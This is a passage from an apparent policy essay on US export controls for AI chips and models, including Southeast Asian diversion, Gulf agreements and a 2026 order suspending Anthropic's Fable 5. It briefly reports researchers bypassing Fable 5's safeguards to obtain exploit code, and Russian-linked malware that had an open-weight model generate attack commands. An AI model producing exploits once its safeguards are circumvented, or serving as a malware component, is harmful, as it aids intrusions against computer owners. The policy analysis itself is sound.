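The operator's duties are binding because the US claims authority over the chip wherever it goes, and because a careful supplier will put the same promises into its contract. But the EAR do not bind a foreign government, so Malaysia owes the United States only what it has agreed to do, although its companies may suffer if it does less than Washington wants.

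Neither column contains a duty to the people whom the security agency detains.

### Written promises and approved customers

End-user statements take little effort, and anyone who lies in one can be punished, but they are much less useful when the question is vague. For example, the Malaysian operator could have truthfully promised to rent only to businesses in South-East Asia if its Chinese-owned tenant had an office in Kuala Lumpur.

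Sometimes the importing state has to vouch for the buyer. For many licensed exports to mainland China, BIS requires a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce about the end user. The statement lets the US take the matter up with the Chinese government if the goods disappear, but it offers little protection if the ministry approves of what the buyer is secretly doing.

A seller's export licence can also depend on what the recipient does. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China sets conditions on the recipient's physical security and its checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The recipient therefore has to satisfy an American regulator, even though the seller applies for the licence.

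An approved-customer scheme gives the importer more reason to behave well than an end-user statement does. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes a scheme in which approved data-centre operators accepted extra requirements in return for quick and reliable deliveries. An operator that lost its approval would lose that benefit from its next delivery, whereas an importer that makes a false end-user statement faces no consequences until someone discovers it. The data-centre scheme has ended, but BIS's general scheme for approved customers remains available, as National Law Review notes.

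### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to set terms for nearly every country at once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three licensing tiers (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The top tier held the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Britain, which could import chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier held China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. The middle tier held all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

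A middle-tier country would have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Small orders and sales to approved operators would not have counted towards the total, and a government could have doubled its allocation by signing a security agreement with Washington, which gave states a reason to take on duties of their own. The allocations also meant that a country's imports did not depend entirely on whether its companies told the truth. Megaspeed's shipment of Blackwell chips to Malaysia in November 2025, at an estimated 947 million TPP, would alone have exceeded the country's three-year allocation.

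The drawback is that a cap applies equally to honest operators and smugglers in the same country, so an honest operator has to wait if a smuggler orders first.

The tiers never had a practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and approved end users had until January 2026 to meet some of the baseline security obligations, according to JD Supra (2025). BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026.

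### The agreements with the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual governments. In May 2025 it reached a technology agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The two governments published summaries of the agreement but not its full terms. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. Reuters reported at the time that a draft would have let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

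In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised smaller purchases, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify. If each chip had the B300's TPP of 54,000, each company could buy 1.89 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country over three years.

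The terms for the Emirates became clearer in July 2026, with the publication of the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). In this rule BIS moved the country into a group that enjoys easier access to many sensitive goods, but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempted three kinds of recipient:

- agencies of the Emirati government, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
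- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS judges them partly on their ability to comply and their record of compliance. This is a fairly sensible way to allocate the duty, since a government's promise is weak evidence that any one data centre will comply, and a company must itself comply to stay on the list.

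The terms for G42 and Core42 are stranger. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company involves, but it implies that the US government would trust the same machines in the same location more if an American company owned them.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that the November 2026 rule preserves the favourable treatment the Emirates received in July. Holland & Knight instead list a new licence requirement for chips going there, with an exception for approved entities. The July text supports Legal 500's reading, because it states that BIS "will continue enforcing" the requirement for everyone who is not on the list, and Squire Patton Boggs read it the same way. The November rule changed only the legal wording. The requirement for the most powerful chips had nominally been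 worldwide, though BIS enforced it only for some destinations. It now covers named destinations, including the Emirates, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. When companies there need a licence, there is a presumption of approval.

BIS applies the same presumption to Saudi Arabia because it is in one of the country groups the presumption covers. Unlike the Emirates, Saudi Arabia has no published list of approved companies, so outsiders have a harder time telling which duties its data centres have accepted.

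### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets, and the US government provides financing and diplomatic support for the proposals it selects. Each package must comply with export controls and with US policy on end users. Many of a foreign buyer's duties would therefore be terms of a contract with American suppliers, and its government might not sign anything.

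A supplier that provides the chips, runs the cloud and maintains the model can see far more of what happens afterwards than one that only ships servers. But the programme's purpose is to sell American technology, and officials who promote a sale are badly placed to insist on conditions that might lose it. BIS's announcement of the November rule, as quoted in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, also combines the two aims of promoting American technology for legitimate purposes abroad and keeping others from exploiting it.

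### What Malaysia and Singapore have done themselves

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the trade ministry for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Malaysia made this rule under its own law on strategic goods, so an operator that secretly sends 1,000 servers to Shenzhen breaks Malaysian law as well as American law.

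The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It would not have stopped Megaspeed's subsidiary from importing Blackwell chips four months later, and it does not control who rents a chip that stays in the country. The operator in the Malaysian case could have supplied its Chinese-owned tenant for years without needing a permit.

Malaysia did more after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments and was tightening its controls. The government also promised to tell data-centre operators not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or serve them. (The US had described three of the listed entities as Malaysian, but Malaysia said only two were.) Here a state carried out the third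 part of the importer's duty, though only after the US had named the companies.

Singapore distinguishes more sharply between its own law and other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls but will act against businesses that use the country to evade them, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The fraud charges Singapore brought over servers in February 2025 were consistent with this position.

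Wong also said that the government tracks the advanced chips used in Singapore and knows "exactly how they are deployed" within its data centres. If so, Singapore already performs much of the second part of the duty for chips within its borders. Wong offered to help US officials carry out checks there, as Singapore did when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025.

Singapore's inspectors cannot check most of the trade, however. On 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong said the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because suppliers ship them straight to their final destinations. Singapore's customs officers cannot open a crate that goes from Taiwan to Johor, but Singapore can examine the paperwork of the company that ordered it.

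### The licence for five countries

BIS's licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026. It also covers transfers within these countries, so the Malaysian operator would now need a licence to sell its old H100s to a university in Penang, unless the university qualifies for an exception. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

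When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the importing country's export controls are and how well that country's officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement, National Law Review reports. A Malaysian operator with perfect records, for example, could therefore lose an order because its government is slow to answer letters from BIS.

The exemption for US-owned recipients depends on a report that the supplier must file by the first business day of the following month. The report has to identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The resulting positions are quite uneven:

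| Recipient of advanced chips | Licence under the destination rules? | BIS's attitude to an application |
|---|---|---|
| G42, until 6 April 2027 | No | None needed |
| An unlisted company in the Emirates | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A Saudi-owned company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| A US-owned company in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | None needed |

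The control on large Chinese tenants under section 744.24 also applies, so neither G42 nor an American cloud company can use its exemption to rent 5,000 H100s to a company headquartered in Beijing.

US officials can question and fine an American parent company, so it is reasonable to ask less of its subsidiaries. That does not justify favouring a company in the Gulf over one in Singapore, which tracks its chips and has already helped US inspectors. BIS favours the Emirates, citing military cooperation, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the country's own trade controls and the BIS officer stationed there. Only the last two bear on whether chips will be diverted.

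BIS has added a warning that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. In response, BIS will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower standing in the US export-control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions would have the widest effect, because they could hurt exporters who have never bought an AI chip. The threat is plausible, since the Commerce Department has already used its trade powers to investigate whether imports of semiconductors, copper, timber and several other goods threaten national security, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. What counts as "tolerating" evasion is less clear. The word ordinarily implies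 that a government knows about the evasion and could act but chooses not to. On that reading, Malaysia would be at fault if it ignored a list of suspicious warehouses, but not if it failed to notice one.

### How governments responded

Malaysia and Singapore chose to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre companies should comply, although he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. A week later, Amir said, "We will comply". Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on arrangements to keep American technology available to trusted users in Singapore.

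Both countries have a lot to lose. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new rule could cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in a worst case, where data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of current construction. That would be a modest loss for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian firms exposed to data-centre expansion, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement. Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion of data-centre investment by February 2026.

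Brazil kept more of its options open. Unnamed officials told Folha de Pernambuco that the government might negotiate or contest the rule (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). But they said the rule had not caused great concern, and that the US had considerable leverage because it controls the supply of chips. The government set up a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that they would compete on unequal terms with subsidiaries of American companies. The complaint has some merit, because a Brazilian cloud provider now has to wait for a licence while Amazon's subsidiary in São Paulo does not.

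China objected most strongly. On 17 November, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the restrictions economic coercion and said Beijing would take "necessary measures" to protect its rights and interests.

### Can one state impose these duties on another?

Nobody asked the five countries whether they agreed to the new requirement. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Juliana Antonelli (2026), of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, argues that Brazil's freedom to decide about its own technological infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. Antonelli still accepts that the US has a serious security case and that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries.

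The US can reply that it is only setting terms for a sale, as a bank does when it asks a borrower to insure a house. CNA quotes Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, who says that knowing your customer "becomes a condition of access to the hardware". On this view, the Malaysian operator agrees to the duty when it orders the chips, and an operator that dislikes the terms can buy from Huawei.

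This reply works well for new orders from buyers who have a choice. It is weaker where Nvidia has most of the market for top-end chips, because an operator that refuses its terms may have no comparable supplier. It fails for machines bought before the rule existed, because the operator had already signed contracts with its tenants when it learned that it needed a licence to keep serving some of them. If a bank added conditions to a mortgage halfway through and threatened never to lend to the borrower again, few people would say that the borrower had consented. Import restrictions are even harder to defend as terms of a sale, because they could punish people who bought nothing.

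The duty may also conflict with Chinese law. In May 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce warned that companies implementing US restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Okun and Viterale point out in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that if Beijing treats the new rule the same way, a company that does business with both countries could not obey both. A duty that creates such a conflict fails Porter and colleagues' condition that a duty should not conflict with the holder's other duties. The operator can avoid the conflict by giving up either its Chinese customers or its American chips, but governments in the region have tried for over a decade to avoid choosing between the two countries.

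An operator can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24 and can apply for permission to rent more. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Okun and Viterale that Washington's message to buyers of high-end chips was "you can't have Chinese customers, period". That message is stricter than the law, but cautious operators may turn away all Chinese customers anyway.

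A state could also have its own reasons to control its data centres. If a tenant in Johor trains a system that helps a foreign agency lock up innocent people, Malaysia has allowed its territory to contribute to a serious wrong, whether or not the US has made a rule about it. The lack of consent therefore counts against the US's authority to impose the duty much more than against the duty itself. If Malaysia set the duty itself, it would probably focus less on whether the tenant's parent company is in Beijing and more on what the tenant is building.

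### Do poorer states have the means to inspect?

A duty should also be achievable. Singapore can afford to track its chips, but a poorer country may have few customs officers who can tell an H100 from an ordinary graphics card, and even fewer who can understand a cloud provider's contracts. A company that wants to divert chips has good reason to seek out such a country.

Counting machines is easier than it sounds, though. Suppose the Malaysian operator has declared 5,000 chips, in 625 servers of eight chips each, and has secretly sent 1,000 of the chips to Shenzhen. One server in five is now missing. An inspector with a list of serial numbers picks 20 servers at random and asks to see them. The chance that all 20 are there is about

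0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

so the inspector has a 99% chance of finding at least one gap, after perhaps an hour in the building. The method is much worse at detecting small thefts. If only five servers are missing, the same sample finds one about 15% of the time. But the large diversions matter most, and for those a country needs a few trained people, a complete list and the right to arrive without warning.

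It could also charge importers a fee. At an assumed $30,000 each, 5,000 chips cost $150 million, so a fee of 0.1% would raise $150,000, enough to pay for many visits. Poor countries that compete for data centres may hesitate to charge even this much. A common fee across the region would help, because operators could not avoid it by moving to a neighbouring country.

Finding out what tenants compute requires legal powers, technical staff and some way to protect confidential data, and even rich countries have little experience of it. The objection is largely right on this point. A poorer state can require operators to keep records of their tenants and hand them over when it has a specific suspicion, but it can't reasonably promise that nobody is misusing a chip.

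The exporting state can supply some of the capacity that the importing state lacks, as BIS has done with its officer in the Emirates and its inspection in Singapore. Such help requires the host's invitation and slightly reduces its sovereignty. Cooperation also has to be mutual, and Singapore says it was not in the Megaspeed case.

The new licensing policy makes limited allowance for this. Even if BIS never accuses a poor state of tolerating evasion, it can count the state's weak export controls against every company that applies from there. Companies in the countries least able to inspect would then find it hardest to buy chips, unless they are American-owned. Some might rent from an American cloud company instead. An adviser to AI companies told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that this would leave them less affected by the rule. Renting would solve much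 of the inspection problem for Washington, but the poorer state would have even less control over the computing power on its own territory, because the people able to shut down the machines would answer to an American company.

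## Exported models, remote access and open weights

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, because a stolen server leaves a gap in the rack. When somebody copies a model, nothing is missing. A large model might have a trillion weights, and at one byte each they fill a terabyte, which fits on a disk the size of a matchbox. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying them would take

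8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. The exporter still has everything it exported, and so does anyone else who made a copy along the way.

A model that customers use over the internet is even harder to describe as an export. The weights might stay in Virginia while a user in Lagos gets answers from the model. US export rules cover commodities, software and technology, and "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An answer containing a working attack program might count as software. A translated menu is neither a commodity nor software, and nobody could use it to build a controlled item. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself, and finds that a model answering in real time fits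 the existing categories awkwardly.

A competitor can also collect millions of a model's answers and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation. With enough answers, the competitor's model can gain some of the original's abilities.

### What the maker can still do afterwards

| | Closed model, called over the internet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the maker see how people use it? | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |
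| Can it cut off one user? | Yes, though the user may return under another name | No |
| Can it repair a fault? | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Can it withdraw the model? | Yes, within hours | Only from its own website |

The maker of a closed model can therefore have duties for as long as it runs the service. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company admits that this has damaged goodwill with customers, some of whom will have promised confidentiality to their own customers. But the practice shows that makers can meet a duty to watch for serious abuse. If a security agency sent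 thousands of street photographs to a closed model and asked it to pick out faces, the maker could hardly claim a year later that it had no way of knowing.

The maker of an open-weight model has no such duty, because it could not carry it out. But its duty before release should be heavier, since otherwise a developer could escape its responsibilities by giving its model to everybody. Release can't be undone, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals out of the model, so the developer should first test it as if its safeguards were already gone. After release, it can still warn users about a fault.

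### The control on closed weights

BIS took the opposite approach to open weights in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule, better known for its country tiers, created the first US control on model weights. The rule placed them under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on the US list of controlled items. BIS reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model, since its architecture is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. It feared that advanced models would help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

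The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, the chip time needed to reach the threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 70 million hours

which is about 25 times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. With 50,000 H100s, roughly the number that the same rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years, it would take about two months. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

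Three kinds of model were exempt even above the threshold:

- models with published weights, which covered most open-weight models;
- closed models that a developer had built from a published one, if the extra training came to no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher;
- closed models that had taken fewer operations to train than the most powerful published model.

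The last exemption meant that the control would have loosened automatically whenever someone published a bigger model. If a Chinese laboratory had released one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed weights up to that level without a licence. This makes sense if the aim is to deny China something it lacks. The first exemption is more awkward, because a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single bank in Brazil but not to publish them for anyone to download. BIS might reply that it is futile to control something anyone can download. That is true once the weights are out, but it does not show that releasing them was harmless.

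Where a licence was required, BIS would presume denial, except for close partners such as Japan and Britain, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US rules. A Chinese company would have needed US permission to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China, as Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out, but few companies seem likely to have applied for it.

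The rule left access to models over the internet almost alone. Under its conditions for approved data centres abroad, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), such access was "not prohibited" and would be prohibited only if the US restricted it at home too. BIS was worried about theft. An operator that stored controlled weights had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, and any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed. For a terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, or some 10,000 words of plain text.

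BIS never enforced any of this, and its rule of 19 November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The US still regulates some models indirectly, through its licences for the chips that train or run them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Between those two dates, the Commerce Department used a letter to control access to a model, which it had chosen not to do in the Diffusion Rule. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

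At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the letter required a licence before the company gave either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to one law firm's account on Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

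The letter cited two legal grounds, according to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

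Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The company's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said that in two weeks the department had worked to keep America in the lead "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could now restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter made no change for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, so for four days the government allowed a few users Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5. This is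 understandable because officials knew who those few users were.

A letter of 30 June told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic made several promises, which it lists in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, share information about serious misuse quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The original letter had demanded that Anthropic prevent foreigners from using the model, and none of these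 measures does that. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concern on that point.

### Why the government acted, and what Anthropic replied

The first letter did not explain what had alarmed the government. Anthropic later wrote that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. A senior administration official attributed the export controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

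Officials may have had another reason. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would distil or reverse-engineer the model. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report is true, it explains why officials used export law much better than the Amazon report does.

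Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. All eight other models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so if the government recalled models for flaws like this one, nobody could release a new model. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a transparent process set out in statute.

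The argument about Kimi is the seller's familiar one that refusal changes nothing, and here it has better evidence behind it than usual. Anyone who wanted that piece of code could have got it from a Chinese model, and an American export control would not have slowed them down by an afternoon. (The tests were Anthropic's own, though, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.)

Hoefer distinguishes two theories of when a government should restrict a model. Under the first, it should do so only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it should do so if the model has a dangerous capability, regardless of who else has it. Anthropic's defence depends on the first theory. The case for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

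Even on the first theory, Anthropic's tests address only part of the worry, because they cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted. The model behind the safeguards is the same as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official could reasonably have wondered what the next bypass would release. However, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a general bypass without finding one, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

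The licence requirement is harder to defend than the worry behind it. If Fable 5 could help people break into computers, it could help American criminals as easily as foreign ones. Yet the letter required a licence to give a Canadian engineer access, but not an American criminal. Nationality is a reasonable test for keeping technology from a foreign army, but a poor one for keeping it from hackers. The new classifier ended the dispute. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, whoever the user is, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

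### What troubled the lawyers

Mayer Brown raise doubts about almost every step in the government's reasoning. The Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, but the letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, which BIS had never done before. Technology has to be necessary or required for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. (The definition in the EAR does include the word "models". It has done so since at least 1996, and its drafters were not thinking of chatbots.)

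The letter also treated access over the internet as a release of technology. That went against BIS's own advisory opinions on remote computing, which were still on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority, was still before Congress.

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter would have applied to every foreign person in the world, including a Norwegian schoolteacher planning a lesson. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about those countries, but find no precedent for using the section to require a licence so broadly.

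In November BIS could tie its control on remote access to chips that are physically shipped, but in June it had only the model's answers to tie a control to.

The order also came ten days after an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release and expressly created no mandatory licensing. Later in June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product will readily comply with such a request. Hoefer worries that actions like these add up to a rule that nobody has written down or consulted on, and that no published standard specifies which test results lead to which restrictions.

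Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order less than two weeks after the shutdown. It dropped the case in early July, after the government had lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without a ruling on BIS's argument that a model's answer is an export, so BIS can use that argument again.

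### Who answers for losses when access ends

Legion's complaint differed from most claims about exported AI because it concerned harm from stopping an export, rather than harm the export did. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion said it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" and called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential".

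"Existential" exaggerates the harm to Legion. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion could go back to the models it had used the week before. Its better argument was that a few weeks matter in its competitive field, although any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it at the same time.

A case with longer reliance would be more serious. Suppose a hospital in Manila has used an American model for a year to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and has dismissed the pharmacists who used to check them. The model stops responding on a Friday, and by Monday a patient has received two drugs that should never be combined. The hospital, the developer and the US government all contributed to this.

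The US government made the decision, but it is the party least likely to pay damages. American law protects it from most claims over policy choices, and a licensing regime that exists for American security gives a patient in Manila no rights. But the government could easily do a great deal to limit the harm. The November rule gave data centres with existing Chinese tenants 90 days, while Anthropic's customers had no notice. An order could exempt hospitals and emergency services for a month unless the danger was too acute to wait that long, and nothing the government published about Fable 5 suggested that it was.

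The developer's position is better, because it obeyed a lawful order, or one it had every reason to treat as lawful. Contracts for online services also usually excuse a supplier that the law prevents from performing. Still, the ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic had no way to tell users apart. No developer could have been expected to prepare for such an order in June 2026, since none had ever received one, but developers will not have that excuse again. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship, according to Mondaq, so next time it may be able to keep its American customers connected. That would not help hospitals in Manila, and the developer's main duty there is to be honest with them about the risk that it will have to cut them off.

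This leaves the hospital, which could have kept a second system or a pharmacist ready. An importer's control over a foreign service includes being able to manage without it, and a health ministry could require hospitals to have a backup before they use such a service. Backups are a real expense, and poorer hospitals will be tempted to skip them.

The hospital could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where the US commerce secretary cannot turn it off. Buyers abroad have had more reason to do this since June 2026. But because the model runs on the user's own machines, its maker also cannot recall it from people who would misuse it.

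### Open weights in other people's hands

In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They built it on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, adapting a fairly small version with 13 billion weights to answer questions about military matters and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that the researchers had acted without authorisation. It also said that the role of a single outdated American model was irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

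Meta could do nothing else, because it had no account to close and a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would have been pointless. It had not broken US export law either, since published weights fall outside the EAR. Under the NESS test, Llama was a cause of ChatBIT, because the other ingredients were not enough without a base model. It is less clear how much Llama added, since Chinese companies had published comparable models by 2024 and the researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount for this kind of training. The case is conclusive evidence that licence terms do not restrain a foreign army, but no one has shown that ChatBIT was ever used in the field or harmed anybody.

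In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software, LAMEHUG, in emails to government officials. The team linked it with moderate confidence to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The software sent plain-language descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, rather than through Alibaba.

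Alibaba could not have stopped the attackers, but Hugging Face could have, by blocking the accounts that their software used. A host therefore has some of the duties of a closed model's maker for as long as it runs the model for others. Even then, the attackers could have rented a server and run Qwen themselves. Alibaba's contribution was also small, because the commands were simple ones that any competent hacker could have written.

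Open weights weaken the chip controls too. The tenant in the Malaysian case needed thousands of chips because it trained its model from scratch. If it had adapted a published model that already recognised people in photographs, it might have needed only a few hundred chips, or fewer. It would then have been under the threshold for a US licence, and the security agency would still have had its face-search system.

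### Importing Chinese weights

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the US is now an importer. Governments first reacted to DeepSeek, whose app became popular worldwide in January 2025. Within weeks, Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems, and Texas banned it from state employees' devices. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months because of how the company handled personal data.

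Most of these measures responded to the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own server sends nothing to China, so the privacy argument doesn't apply. A rule that bans "DeepSeek" without distinguishing the app from the weights may stop an agency from using a safe copy, though a government might reasonably decide that it can't rely on its staff to tell them apart.

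Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have kept federal agencies from using models made in China and a few other countries. The Commerce Department can already restrict technology from foreign adversaries, and has used this power to ban Russian antivirus software and Chinese software in cars.

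A ban on government use is easy to enforce because the government knows what it buys. A general import ban would be much harder to enforce, because customs officers cannot intercept a file and many thousands of copies of the published models are already on American computers. Officials could order American hosts to remove the models and forbid companies to sell products built on them. This would stop most businesses but not criminals, whose use is the most important to prevent.

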